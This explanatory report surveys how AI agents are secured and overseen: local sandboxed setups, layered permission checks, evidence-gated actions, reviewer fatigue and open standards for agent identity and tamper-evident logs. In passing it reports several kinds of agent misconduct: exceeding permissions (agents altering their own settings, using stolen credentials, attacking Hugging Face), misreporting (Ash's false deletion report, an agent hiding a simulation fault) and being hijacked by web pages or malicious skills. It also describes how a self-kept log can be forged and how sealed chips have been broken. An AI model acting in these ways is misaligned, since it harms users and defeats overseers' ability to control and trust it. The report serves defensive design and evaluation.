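Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) that people run agents far too casually. He collects security researchers' complaints about the agent software OpenClaw. The researchers reported that agents could change their own critical settings without asking anyone. In one demonstration, a malicious web page got an agent to download and run a program when its user had asked only for a summary. Researchers also examined "skills", add-on files that teach an agent new tasks, and found malicious instructions in about 15% of them. Buterin blames the culture around such software more than the OpenClaw team.

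He also objects to sending any private data to AI companies. He keeps the model and the files on his own computer as far as possible. He uses Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, with a small agent program called pi, which is also the core of OpenClaw. A local copy of Wikipedia and a collection of technical manuals let the agent answer some questions without sending them to a search engine.

Buterin runs most of his AI programs in a sandbox tied to one folder. A program started there can see only the files in that folder and any others he allows, and he can restrict its network connections. A hijacked agent working on a flashcard app could not read his tax records, for example. Some other agents watch for malicious behaviour as it happens, but Buterin thinks damage can occur too quickly for monitoring alone to prevent it.

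Buterin wrote a separate program to handle the agent's messages. It lets the agent read his e-mail and his chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and send messages to him. Before the agent can write to anyone else, Buterin has to confirm the message in a pop-up window. The agent has no other route to his accounts, so an attacker who takes over the model still cannot message other people without his confirmation. In the "Agents of Chaos" experiment, by contrast, someone pretending to be Chris could get Ash to send all its contacts a false emergency warning about a named person.

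Even with the messaging program, an agent that can read private messages and search the web could leak a message by typing it into a search engine. Buterin suggests, as a possible extension, allowing only programs without internet access to read private messages.

Buterin recommends the same kind of gatekeeper for payments. An agent might spend up to $100 a day from an Ethereum wallet without confirmation, and a human would have to approve anything above that. A thief who controlled the agent could take $3,000 in a month if the owner never checked, but could not empty the wallet overnight. Buterin would also limit the number of payments and the data attached to them, because an agent could leak private information by hiding it in a public transaction.

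### Requiring the human and the model to agree

Buterin's general rule is that a risky action should need approval from both the human and the model. He compares this to two-factor login, in which a stolen password is useless without a second proof of identity.

The rule is useful only if the person and the model make different mistakes, and Buterin gives reasons to hope that they do. People get distracted, fall for tricks and do not study large collections of past scams, but a model may recognise a standard fraud that its owner has never seen. An attacker can refine a message until it works on a particular model, though that message may look bizarre to a person. When Buterin tested his messaging program with a scam e-mail, the model refused to write it the first time and advised him to reconsider the second time.

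Buterin calls this a hope, and it is a plausible one. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, in which few testers refused a dangerous command, suggests that the human half of the check may be weak. Buterin's arrangement should do better because it requires approval less often. Reading, searching and writing notes to himself need no approval, so confirmation windows are fairly unusual. But someone who sends sixty e-mails a day through an agent would soon approve them without reading them.

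The two checks can also fail together. If the owner knows about an action only from the model's description, a mistaken model will mislead the owner too. Ash's report that it had deleted the secret would have passed such a check. The owner therefore needs to see the actual message or payment.

Requiring approval from both the human and the model lets the model veto its owner's decisions, which is odd in a scheme for human control. Buterin would let the human overrule the model, but only after a delay or some extra effort. That suits large payments, because an hour's wait does little harm and a mistake may be permanent. It would be a bad rule for stopping an agent, because one person's decision ought to be enough to do that.

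### What running the model at home costs

Buterin measured how many tokens per second two sizes of Qwen3.5 produced on three machines. The two models have 35 billion and 122 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Machine | 35-billion model | 122-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 graphics chip | 90 | Does not fit |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 51 | 18 |
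| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop machine | 60 | 22 |

He considers anything below 50 tokens a second too slow to be worthwhile, and 90 ideal. By that standard the larger model is too slow on all three machines, and even the smaller one needs expensive hardware. For people who cannot afford it, he suggests buying a machine with friends and connecting to it remotely, but whoever administers the shared machine could probably read the others' files unless the group took precautions.

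The smaller model is good at familiar work. It wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt. Buterin says laptops can already handle transcription, translation, summaries and proofreading well. The model also gave him a distance of 312.5 km for walking from Paris to Rome and back, when the true distance is 2,768 km.

The model failed on a harder programming job, which involved turning data into a point on a particular elliptic curve, a step in some digital signature schemes. The program had to be in Vyper, a language for smart contracts. Buterin repeatedly asked the model to fix its mistakes, then tried to write the code himself, and finally sent the problem to Claude, which solved it at the first attempt. He also says the smaller model on a laptop is not powerful enough to improve a program on its own, which is the sort of task autonomous agents are for.

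The numbers come from one person's trials in April, not a benchmark. By November, Willison was writing about a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that ran on his laptop and could interpret the weights of other models. Hosted models have also improved since then, so a gap remains, but a laptop can probably now do more of an ordinary user's work.

The setup also takes a lot of skill and time. Buterin changed his operating system, wrote his own messaging program and struggled to get a ready-made research tool to work inside his sandbox. For most people, this effort may be a bigger obstacle than the speed of the model. Buterin also warns readers not to copy his tools and assume they are safe.

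### Using a stronger model without telling it everything

Local models are not good enough for some of Buterin's most important work, so he proposes several ways to reduce what a remote provider learns.

The simplest approach is to have the local model remove private details before it passes a question on. He would prefer the local model to handle the whole task and query a stronger one only when necessary, revealing as little as possible. This relies heavily on the weaker model to identify what is private and where it lacks the knowledge to answer.

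A second approach hides who is asking. With a zero-knowledge proof, a user could show that a request is paid for without revealing which customer is paying, and the provider could not link one request to the next. The user would also need a *mixnet*, a network that shuffles many people's traffic together, because otherwise their internet address would identify them. The provider can still read the requests, and can identify a user who asks a sufficiently personal question.

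The provider could also run the model in a trusted execution environment. The user's computer would check an attestation that the sealed program only decrypts the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer, without keeping a record. Buterin acknowledges that people break such hardware "all the time" and regards it as a way to reduce leaks rather than eliminate them. *Fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, would give a stronger guarantee, but it is still so slow that anyone who could afford to run a model remotely this way could afford to run the same model at home.

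These measures would protect people from a prying company, but they would also make misuse harder for the company to notice. A provider that cannot link requests may miss someone planning a break-in, because each request can look harmless on its own and the plan may be recognisable only from many of them together. Buterin's proposal for anonymous access includes financial penalties for abusive requests, and he suggests that a model agreed on in advance could judge disputes while a smart contract enforces the result. The penalties could deter requests that are plainly abusive in themselves, but they would do much less to prevent a harmful plan divided into innocent-looking steps.

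### Careless and malicious owners

The dangers Buterin lists, which are leaked data, a hijacked or clumsy model, hidden backdoors and faulty software, all threaten the owner. *IronCurtain*, another personal agent with a sandbox and a log of its actions, similarly aims to protect its owner. Its developer considers hijacking through hostile text an unsolved problem and defines a secure agent as one whose actions match the intentions of the person who instructed it, a definition that includes an agent faithfully carrying out its owner's fraud.

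Buterin's safeguards would not slow such an owner down. A fraudster would approve the fraudulent e-mail in the confirmation window. If the model refused to help, he could switch to one that would. On his own computer he has the same privacy that protects an honest user's medical questions, with no provider to notice the pattern or close his account.

Careless owners are probably far more common. They can install OpenClaw, leave command approval off, skip the sandbox and add a skill that nobody has checked. Buterin's design would protect them if they adopted it, but the people most likely to adopt it already worry about security. Making the safe settings the default would help more people than publishing a better setup for experts. It would also interrupt users more often, and OpenClaw's developers have so far chosen convenience.

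Agents that people run themselves have no central operator to make up for these differences between owners. A company that hosts an agent can correct a dangerous fault for all its customers overnight. The OpenClaw project can publish a correction, but it cannot make owners install it. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Such a rule is much easier to enforce in an office than on a private laptop.

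Mavračić, who directs Symbiotic Dynamics, accepts that no central party can see what such agents do once people run them themselves. He proposes giving each agent a set of rules that travels with it and allows, blocks or escalates every action at the moment of decision. Such rules could have stopped Ash from wiping its e-mail set-up if Ash had been unable to edit them. They would not stop an owner who controls the machine and can delete them.

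Whoever deals with a self-hosted agent has the least information about how it is controlled. A hotel that receives a booking from one cannot tell whether the agent's owner confirmed the payment, left every safeguard off, or lost control of the agent to someone else.

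## Permissions delegated from a human

Establishing how an agent is controlled is easier inside a single company, which issues every login and can tie each agent's permissions to those of a named employee. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes such a system, in which agents help to run the network equipment in a major cloud provider's data centres. Rule-making is decentralised, because each team decides what agents may do with the tools it owns, but one company still runs the whole system and can switch it off.

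In this setting, one badly configured device can cause a regional outage that affects millions of people. Ordinary access rules cover people, who log in and make decisions, and programs that always do the same thing. An agent may respond differently to the same input, and text hidden in an incident report can hijack it. According to Malik and colleagues, companies tend to give agents either read-only access, which makes them much less useful, or all the permissions of the people they work for.

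### One request, step by step

In the Microsoft system, an agent has no authority of its own. Every request carries a *compound identity* with three parts: a token from the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident the agent is investigating. The agent can never do more than that person could, and can usually do much less.

The system then checks five layers of permission:

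1. **Platform:** does the requester belong to a group that may use the platform at all?
2. **Tool:** may this agent use this tool? It might have access to the service that maps the network but not to the one that controls devices.
3. **Function:** may it perform this operation, such as reading a device's details or changing its settings?
4. **Parameter:** are the values in the request acceptable? A rule can block any environment whose name starts with "prod", for production.
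5. **Context:** do the circumstances allow it? A rule might require an open incident and limit the agent to ten devices.

The system refuses anything that no rule permits, and a refusal at one layer is enough to block a request.

Suppose an engineer called Priya asks an agent to find out why a switch in data centre 1 is losing traffic. The agent considers five actions:

| Action | Priya's permissions | Agent's role | Tool owner's policy | Current context | Result |
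|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the faulty switch's status | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read a switch in data centre 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Download the whole network map | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read the security team's logs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Change the switch's settings | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The agent may perform only the actions in the intersection of four sets, H ∩ A ∩ P ∩ C, where H is what the human may do, A is what the agent's role covers, P is what the owner's policy permits and C is what the context allows. Each set here contains four of the five actions, but only one action is in all four sets. An attacker who hijacked the agent could use it only to read the status of one switch.

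If the agent concludes that the switch needs new settings, it has to call a *playbook*, a fixed series of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Playbooks can hold limited permission to make changes for up to eight hours at a time. Several people must approve each of the riskiest changes to live systems, and an agent cannot start that approval process.

This leaves the agent with some influence, because it recommends which playbook to run and when. Testing a procedure for taking a switch out of service doesn't prevent it from being run on the wrong switch.

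### Rules that each team owns

Each team keeps its policy in a human-readable text file. A designated reviewer has to approve any change, which then takes effect within 30 seconds. For the first three months, a central team managed all the policies. After the tool teams took over in the fourth month, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Some of this improvement may reflect experience, because the system was new when the central team managed the policies.

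The platform team still sets limits that the other teams can't override. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement also relies on every team to know enough about security to write sound rules. The parameter rules match patterns of text, so a rule that blocks names starting with "prod" would not protect a live system named "main".

### Widening an agent's authority

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how a company can trust agents with more over time. An agent starts by suggesting actions for a person to carry out. At the second level, it acts after a person approves, and at the third, it acts first and a person reviews the result. At the fourth, it handles approved types of incident without human involvement, and at the fifth and highest, it can also revise its own procedures.

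Promotion requires sustained good results on several measures, including how often people overrule the agent and how often its changes have to be reversed. Demotion is automatic. If failures on one type of incident pass a threshold, the agent loses authority over that type, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. It makes sense for demotion to be faster than promotion, since a delay in restraining a bad agent does more harm than a delay in promoting a good one. The highest level is harder to defend. Playbooks are safer than agents because people have reviewed them, and they would lose that advantage if an agent could rewrite them without review.

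Malik's *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) reports the results of giving agents greater authority in a network of more than 12 million devices with about 3,000 incidents a day. Common types of incident had taken an average of 10.2 hours to resolve, which fell to five minutes for those that agents resolved alone. Engineers probably gave agents the more predictable incidents first, which may explain part of the difference. In six months the agents went from handling 12 types of incident to 47. Malik warns of "authority creep", in which agents gradually act beyond the range that anyone has tested.

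### Eight months without an unauthorised write

The access-control system had been running for eight months when Malik and colleagues reported on it. It governed over 60 playbooks and more than 20 agents, which performed about 450 operations a day. The system recorded no unauthorised writes (actions that change something) and blocked 47 attempts to gain extra permissions. Checking a request took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% of checks finished within 8.1 milliseconds. The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day.

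These figures are good evidence that detailed checks need not slow agents down. The safety record is harder to interpret. The rules barred agents from all writes to the core platform and the network devices, so the record shows that the block worked, but it is little evidence of what agents would have done with more freedom. The record would also count a harmful change as authorised if the rules allowed it.

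The study also had no comparison group of similar agents running under ordinary access rules for the same eight months, so we can't tell how many outages the system prevented. Malik and colleagues were also evaluating a system they had built. Their most persuasive evidence for it is that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permissions, often because they had hallucinated abilities they did not have.

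An agent can act on a person's behalf only while that person is logged in, which is a problem when equipment fails overnight. Each action can then be traced to a name in the log, but a name alone is not enough to meet the tracing condition, because Priya may have started the agent without knowing which playbooks it could call.

These controls work only if agents' requests go through the system. OpenAI's agents used strangers' login credentials, and an agent that logs in with a stolen password looks like a person. The identities are also meaningful only within the company. Another organisation would need a name it could verify for itself.

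### Evidence before an irreversible act

A permission check can establish that an agent may release new software, but not that the software works. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes to address this by requiring evidence at the moment of action. Hospitals and courts have long worked in a similar way. For example, a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence, but nobody has to monitor the doctor's thoughts.

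Under this proposal the agent can plan however it likes, but it has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions. It works as a courier, collecting evidence and taking it to a gatekeeper called the hub. To release software, for example, it would go through these steps:

1. The agent tells the hub what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identification number for this request and a list of the evidence required.
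2. The agent visits the testing service, the code-review service and the security scanner. Each one signs a statement of its findings, which includes the request's number and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, the number and the expiry times, and makes sure that nothing is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the software must have passed its tests, the tests must cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must have approved it, and no review comments or serious security flaws may remain.
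5. If the evidence satisfies the rule, the hub releases the software or gives the agent a permit for that one action. It records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

The agent cannot forge the statements because it does not have the services' signing keys. It cannot reuse last week's test results either, since they carry a different number and have expired.

For each governed action, the organisation publishes a machine-readable file called a *skill contract*. The agent reads it to learn what evidence the action requires, the addresses of the services that supply that evidence and the format they use. If a hospital decided to require a kidney test before a certain prescription, it could add the test to the file. The agent would read the new requirement the next time it tried to prescribe, without needing to be retrained or reprogrammed.

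One approved action can also be a condition for another. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, an agent can prescribe for a transferred patient only if it presents a signed receipt showing that the release of the patient's records went through the same process.

Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept, so there are no results from real use to compare with Microsoft's. The two approaches complement each other. Before an agent acts on a device, Malik's architecture already checks that there is enough spare equipment to cover the loss of that device. Salfeld-Nebgen would have an independent source sign a statement confirming this, so an auditor could verify it later without relying on the company's word.

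How independent the sources are depends on who runs them. If one department holds the keys to all three software services, a single corrupt or careless administrator can supply all the evidence. A correctly signed statement can still be false. The evidence expires because facts can change after a check. The hub centralises power, because whoever runs it can refuse a valid request or carry out an action without evidence. An outsider who read the log would discover an action carried out without evidence.

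Somebody also has to decide which actions are risky enough to require several signed statements. Collecting them takes time, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that this may be too slow for routine work.

### How much people can review

Both systems leave some decisions to people, who have limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs, and C is the time reviewers have.

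Human approval of all 450 daily operations of Microsoft's agents, at two minutes each, would take 15 hours a day, or about two full-time reviewers. Approving a repair for each of the 3,000 daily incidents that Malik reports, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours a day, or 32 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The number of agents can also double much faster than a company can recruit and train reviewers.

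A company could meet the limit by cutting the time for each review, but the reviews would get worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of the same thing among people who review code from AI agents. Between each reviewer's early and late reviews in open-source projects, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Improvement in the agents' code seems a less likely explanation, because the trend remained after Yu and colleagues controlled for the date, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. They conclude that habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, though a study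 of this kind can't rule out others.

Reviewers may also lack the information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain anything. In 80 reports, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

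Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how common that choice was among Claude Code users in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

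Anthropic infers that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, which is too late for an action that can't be undone. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may have turned it off only because they disliked it. Anthropic has since made its automatic check the default, so users no longer have to choose between approving everything and checking nothing.

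Reserving human review for irreversible actions could make it manageable, reducing the work by a factor of about a hundred. In Anthropic's data, only about 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to Microsoft's 450 daily operations, people would have about four to review each day, which would take 20 minutes at five minutes each. The share could be quite different in network repair, since nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data came from software engineering, and Claude itself classified them.

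Reviewers who see only four cases a day may lose the skill to judge them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems erodes the abilities that oversight requires, and that companies should design agents to keep those abilities in use. Regular practice on realistic cases would help, but it would take up some of the time that the agents save.

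### When every part follows the rules

Individual agents can all pass their checks while the overall result is bad. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) demonstrate this in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* with a simulation of lending. They work at the Santander banking group's AI lab, but the simulation does not use the bank's data.

In the simulation, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy. One group has short credit histories, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending program deducts something for uncertainty:

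score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

Here λ is the program's degree of caution. The uncertainty is 0.30 for people with long histories and 0.65 for people with short ones. Suppose λ = 0.3 and two applicants have the same estimate of 0.50, but the first has a long history and the second a short one. The first scores 0.41 and the second about 0.31. If the program lends to anyone above 0.35, only the first gets a loan.

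The local check tests whether the program treats applicants with equal scores equally, which it always does. But all 200 programs in the simulation become more cautious in response to the same signal about the bank's losses. At λ = 1, the deductions would be 0.30 and 0.65, and the gap between the two applicants would have more than tripled. Over the simulation, the difference between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points with no violations of the local check.

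The example does not depend on having many agents, because a single program with the same formula would discriminate in the same way. The local check measures the wrong thing. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues state that they have not shown agents conspiring or that all such systems go wrong. Their result still matters for delegated permissions, because every rule in a system like Microsoft's applies to one request at a time.

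Permissions can combine badly in a more direct way. Suppose one agent may read salary records and save summaries in a shared folder, while another may read the folder and e-mail suppliers. Each request is within its agent's permissions, but together the agents can e-mail salary data to suppliers. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not fully handle cases where one agent's output becomes another's input. Salfeld-Nebgen likewise admits that an agent could split a harmful goal into steps that each have valid evidence.

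For this reason, DeBardeleben recommends auditing the whole sequence of actions. An agent trying to rescue a failed physics simulation might loosen an accuracy setting, switch off a warning, then run the job again. Each step could look reasonable on its own, and only someone who saw all three would realise that the agent was hiding the fault.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a broader remedy called ARIA. A bank would keep a register of its agents and a map of the data and tools they share. It would monitor results across all the agents as well as checking each one, and if the results passed a limit, it would reduce the agents' authority in stages, up to shutting them down. In the lending simulation the limit was a gap of 5 percentage points. When the gap exceeded it, the control system downgraded a tenth of the programs and applied a correction in proportion to the excess. This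 kept the gap at 5.2 points.

Monitoring was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice, because the monitor always had the exact gap, whereas a real bank may not know which group an applicant belongs to. The simulation also left out what the bank would lose by restraining its programs. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present ARIA as a design to test, and they name the results that would count against it.

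ARIA also includes an early-warning measure, M₂ = 1 − D / log 2, where D (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far the agents' mix of decisions has moved from the expected mix. A value of 1 means the two match. In a second simulation, M₂ typically gave a warning 65 steps before agents broke a rule, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted forbidden actions. The test favoured M₂ because the simulated agents always changed their harmless behaviour before they did anything forbidden. M₂ would miss a harm that left the mix of decisions unchanged.

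The remedy works against decentralisation, because somebody must be able to see what all the agents are doing and restrain them. A bank can give that job to its risk department, though de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that the same monitoring could be used to spy on staff or customers. If the agents belonged to several banks, a monitor would need records from all of them, which competitors would have good reasons not to share.

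## Open standards for agent identity and evidence

A bank and a hotel can check each other's agents only if they agree on how an agent identifies itself and what counts as a record of its actions. In 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software, took in three projects that offer shared formats for this. Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent to an internet domain name. TRACE provides hardware-signed evidence of which program ran and under which policy. Proof-of-Control is meant to provide evidence of an agent's conduct that anyone can check. All three decentralise checking, but each agent still has an operator, who may be the only one able to stop it.

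### One booking under three standards

The projects are separate, and the example below combines them only for illustration. Suppose a company with the domain travelfirm.example runs an agent that books a customer a hotel room in Paris, with a £500 limit.

The hotel first wants to know whom the agent represents. With ANS, the company registers the agent under its own domain name and publishes the agent's identity through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to find websites. The standard builds on website certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a certain domain. The hotel's software can look up the agent's name, find its public key and ask the agent to sign a random number. An impostor without the matching secret key cannot produce a valid signature, so this check is much stronger than trusting a Discord display name, as Ash did in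 the "Agents of Chaos" experiment.

The hotel now knows that whoever controls travelfirm.example vouches for the agent, but it may not know who that is. Anyone can buy a domain for a few pounds, including one that resembles a famous company's. According to the Linux Foundation's June announcement (2026), ANS also supports Legal Entity Identifiers, which are codes for registered organisations, so a cautious hotel could insist on one.

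According to the same announcement, ANS will let people verify an agent's permissions and whether its code is unchanged. A directory entry alone cannot establish this. The company could publish a fingerprint of the approved program, but the hotel would still need evidence that the agent is running that program.

TRACE is designed to supply such evidence. The company runs its agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that can issue attestations. According to the Linux Foundation's description from August, a TRACE record binds the runtime environment, the software, the policies, the types of data involved and the tools the agent used. For the Paris booking, the record could show that the approved version of the agent ran under a policy capping payments at £500. The record is portable, so an auditor could check it in the same way if the company moved the agent to another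 cloud provider. The most obvious users of TRACE are business customers and regulators who want proof that a company handled sensitive data as promised.

Proof-of-Control is broader and less developed. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026) presents version 0.1 as a standard for tamper-evident evidence that an agent stayed within its controls, tied to a known operator. The evidence is supposed to come from the mechanism as the agent acts, and to cover provenance, privacy, portability, authorisation, identity and security. A travel insurer could then check the booking without special access to the company's systems or relying on its account of what happened.

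### A log with three entries

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), one vendor's draft that is not part of any of the three projects, describes a simple way to make a tamper-evident log. A *hash function* called SHA-256 computes the chained fingerprints, each 64 characters long. The agent's software then signs a final fingerprint computed from all the others.

A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, computes each new fingerprint by adding the payment to the previous fingerprint, multiplying the sum by 7 and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

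| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train, £95 | 7 × (0 + 95) = 665 | 665 |
| 2 | Hotel, £240 | 7 × (665 + 240) = 6,335 | 335 |
| 3 | Museum, £30 | 7 × (335 + 30) = 2,555 | 555 |

The company signs the last fingerprint, 555, and sends it to the insurer.

Suppose the company later changes the hotel payment from £240 to £140. Anyone who repeats the calculation for entry 2 gets 635 instead of 335. The company could replace the old fingerprint with the new one, but that changes the third fingerprint, and the chain ends in 655. If the company instead deletes the hotel entry and joins the museum entry to the train entry, the chain ends in 865. The insurer has 555 on file, so it detects either change.

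Deleting the last entry is harder to detect, because the first two entries still form a correct chain ending in 335. The deletion can be detected only by comparing 335 with the insurer's copy of 555. The company's signature would not help, because the company holds the key and can sign the shortened chain.

The toy rule is also easy to fool. If the company changed the hotel payment to £1,240, every fingerprint would stay the same. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries that have the same fingerprint.

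Now suppose the agent also sent £200 to a stranger, and its software never logged the payment. The agent has spent £565, which is over the limit, but the chain still ends in 555 and the insurer's check succeeds. Stone acknowledges that an agent that keeps its own log can build a false but consistent chain from the start, and recommends giving the logging to a separate trusted process, a hardware module or an outside service. The insurer could also compare the log with records the agent cannot edit, such as a bank statement. If every payment has to go through a gatekeeper, like the hub in Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal, the gatekeeper can log payments the agent would leave out.

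The fingerprint in Stone's draft leaves out each action's inputs and outputs, so that people can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. As a result, someone could alter the web address that an agent visited and the chain would still pass. That seems an unnecessary weakness, since the software could remove the passwords first and then fingerprint what remained. The draft may change, but a buyer of any "verifiable" log should ask which parts of an entry the fingerprint covers.

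### Wang's case for machines checking machines

Tricia Wang leads the Advanced AI Society, which created Proof-of-Control. In an interview with Roberts (2026, *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*), she argued that human approval is impractical once agents carry out trillions of transactions, and that only machines can monitor other machines at that scale. At ten seconds each, a trillion approvals would occupy about 1.4 million people working full-time for a year, which supports her argument.

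Her argument is weaker if only irreversible actions need approval. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, about 11,000 people could review them. That is a lot of people, but the work would be spread across companies worldwide.

Wang also objects to relying on the companies that run the agents, which she calls "trust me, bro". OpenAI's agent break-ins of 2026 are good evidence for her view, since Australia's government had to wait for OpenAI to decide to tell it about them. She calls relying on an outside evaluator such as METR "trust *those* bros". METR's researchers had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could examine and publish, and anyone else who wanted to check their findings would also have needed OpenAI's permission.

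She proposes instead that agents prove they have authority for whatever they do, using decentralised tools that prevent them from falsifying their logs. The Society wants to use blockchains to hold the records and zero-knowledge proofs to limit what a check reveals. The logs need to be confidential because a public log would show where the traveller slept.

Records of this kind would not replace METR's work, however. METR's researchers worked out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face by reading the agents' written reasoning, and they could not have learned this from a list of authorised and unauthorised actions. Evaluators would still be better off with logs that the operator could not secretly edit.

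Checking by machine also shifts trust to whoever writes the checking software and defines the controls. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust wants people to trust the mechanism instead of the operator's account, but most people cannot inspect the mechanism themselves and would rely on an insurer or a consumer group to do it. This would still improve on a single evaluator, because several such organisations could check the same record independently and the operator could not choose among them.

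### Who backs the standards

Most of the backers sell something that the standards would make more useful:

| Standard | Backers | What they sell or advocate |
|---|---|---|
| ANS | GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Infoblox, Salesforce, Cisco and others | Domain names, DNS services, business software and network equipment |
| TRACE | OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Technology Innovation Institute | Software for sealed computing, the chips it runs on and cloud services; the institute does research |
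| Proof-of-Control | Advanced AI Society | Open verification, partly with blockchain technology |

GoDaddy would gain customers if every business needed a domain name for its agents, and AMD and Intel would gain if every agent needed a sealed chip. These companies also know their own technology and can put a standard into use quickly. Because they stand to profit, there is reason to ask whether a cheaper method would do the same job. An ordinary log copied to a second company may be enough for an agent that only drafts e-mails.

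Roberts, who covers cryptocurrency for Fortune, concedes that critics could dismiss Proof-of-Control as self-serving. The Society's ranks include Chris Giancarlo, a former US financial regulator nicknamed "Crypto Dad", and Sheila Warren, once a prominent advocate of cryptocurrency. Against this criticism, Roberts points to advisers from outside cryptocurrency, such as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and to the Linux Foundation's decision to host the standard. That decision is weaker support than it sounds, because Proof-of-Control is a "community lab" there, a status the foundation gives to early work without having found that it succeeds.

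### What adoption there is

ANS has the best-documented start. When the project launched on 10 November, the Linux Foundation reported that it had eleven supporting organisations and a seven-document specification. AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service, another of the foundation's projects, can verify ANS identities. ANS Finder, a search tool, has passed the conformance tests of a separate standard for finding agents. These developer tools show that others can build on the specification, but not that hotels or banks have begun to turn away agents without a name.

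So far, the evidence for TRACE and Proof-of-Control covers only their sponsors and launches. All three projects start from little existing use, since Staufer and colleagues found in their survey that signed requests were rare.

A standard binds only the people who adopt it. An agent that logs in with stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did, would not identify itself by its ANS name. Hugging Face could have refused every visitor without a verified name, but that would have shut out many legitimate users, including people who run OpenClaw at home and don't own a domain.

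Proponents reply that adoption will spread through commerce. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust describes a flywheel in which each new user makes the evidence more valuable to the next, because buyers, insurers and regulators can all read the same record. This could work in business markets, where an insurer can charge more to cover an agent with no records. Criminals would have little reason to take part, though their agents could stand out once most legitimate agents carry identification. The same flywheel can also entrench a poor standard.

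### What a correct record leaves out

Evidence of what an agent did doesn't stop it from breaking its limits. If an insurer discovers on Tuesday that an agent broke its limit on Monday, the money may already be gone. Proof-of-Control is supposed to go further by requiring an agent to show its authority for an action, so a hotel could refuse a booking that arrived without proof. This works only if the other party checks the proof first, and the check delays the transaction.

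An agent with valid authority can still do harm. The traveller's agent could stay under £500 but book her into a hotel beside a motorway building site, and every record would be in order. The problem in the Santander researchers' lending simulation was the approved policy itself, so it would have remained even if ANS had named every program and TRACE had confirmed that each ran under that policy.

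An attestation may also cover less than it seems to. When an agent relies on a model on another company's servers, a sealed chip can attest to the agent's own program but not to the remote model, unless the model's provider also issues an attestation. Even then, the attestation only identifies the model and doesn't show what it will do.

Sealed chips have been broken, as Buterin warned. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations. Anyone with those keys can falsely attest that an approved program is running.

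Intel and AMD don't intend these features to resist attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable when the threat is a remote hacker, but it is a serious gap when the purpose is to check the operator, who may own the machine. The company could instead rent a server from a cloud provider, which puts the hardware out of its reach, but the insurer would then have to trust the provider's staff as well as the chip's manufacturer.

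### The December warnings about encryption

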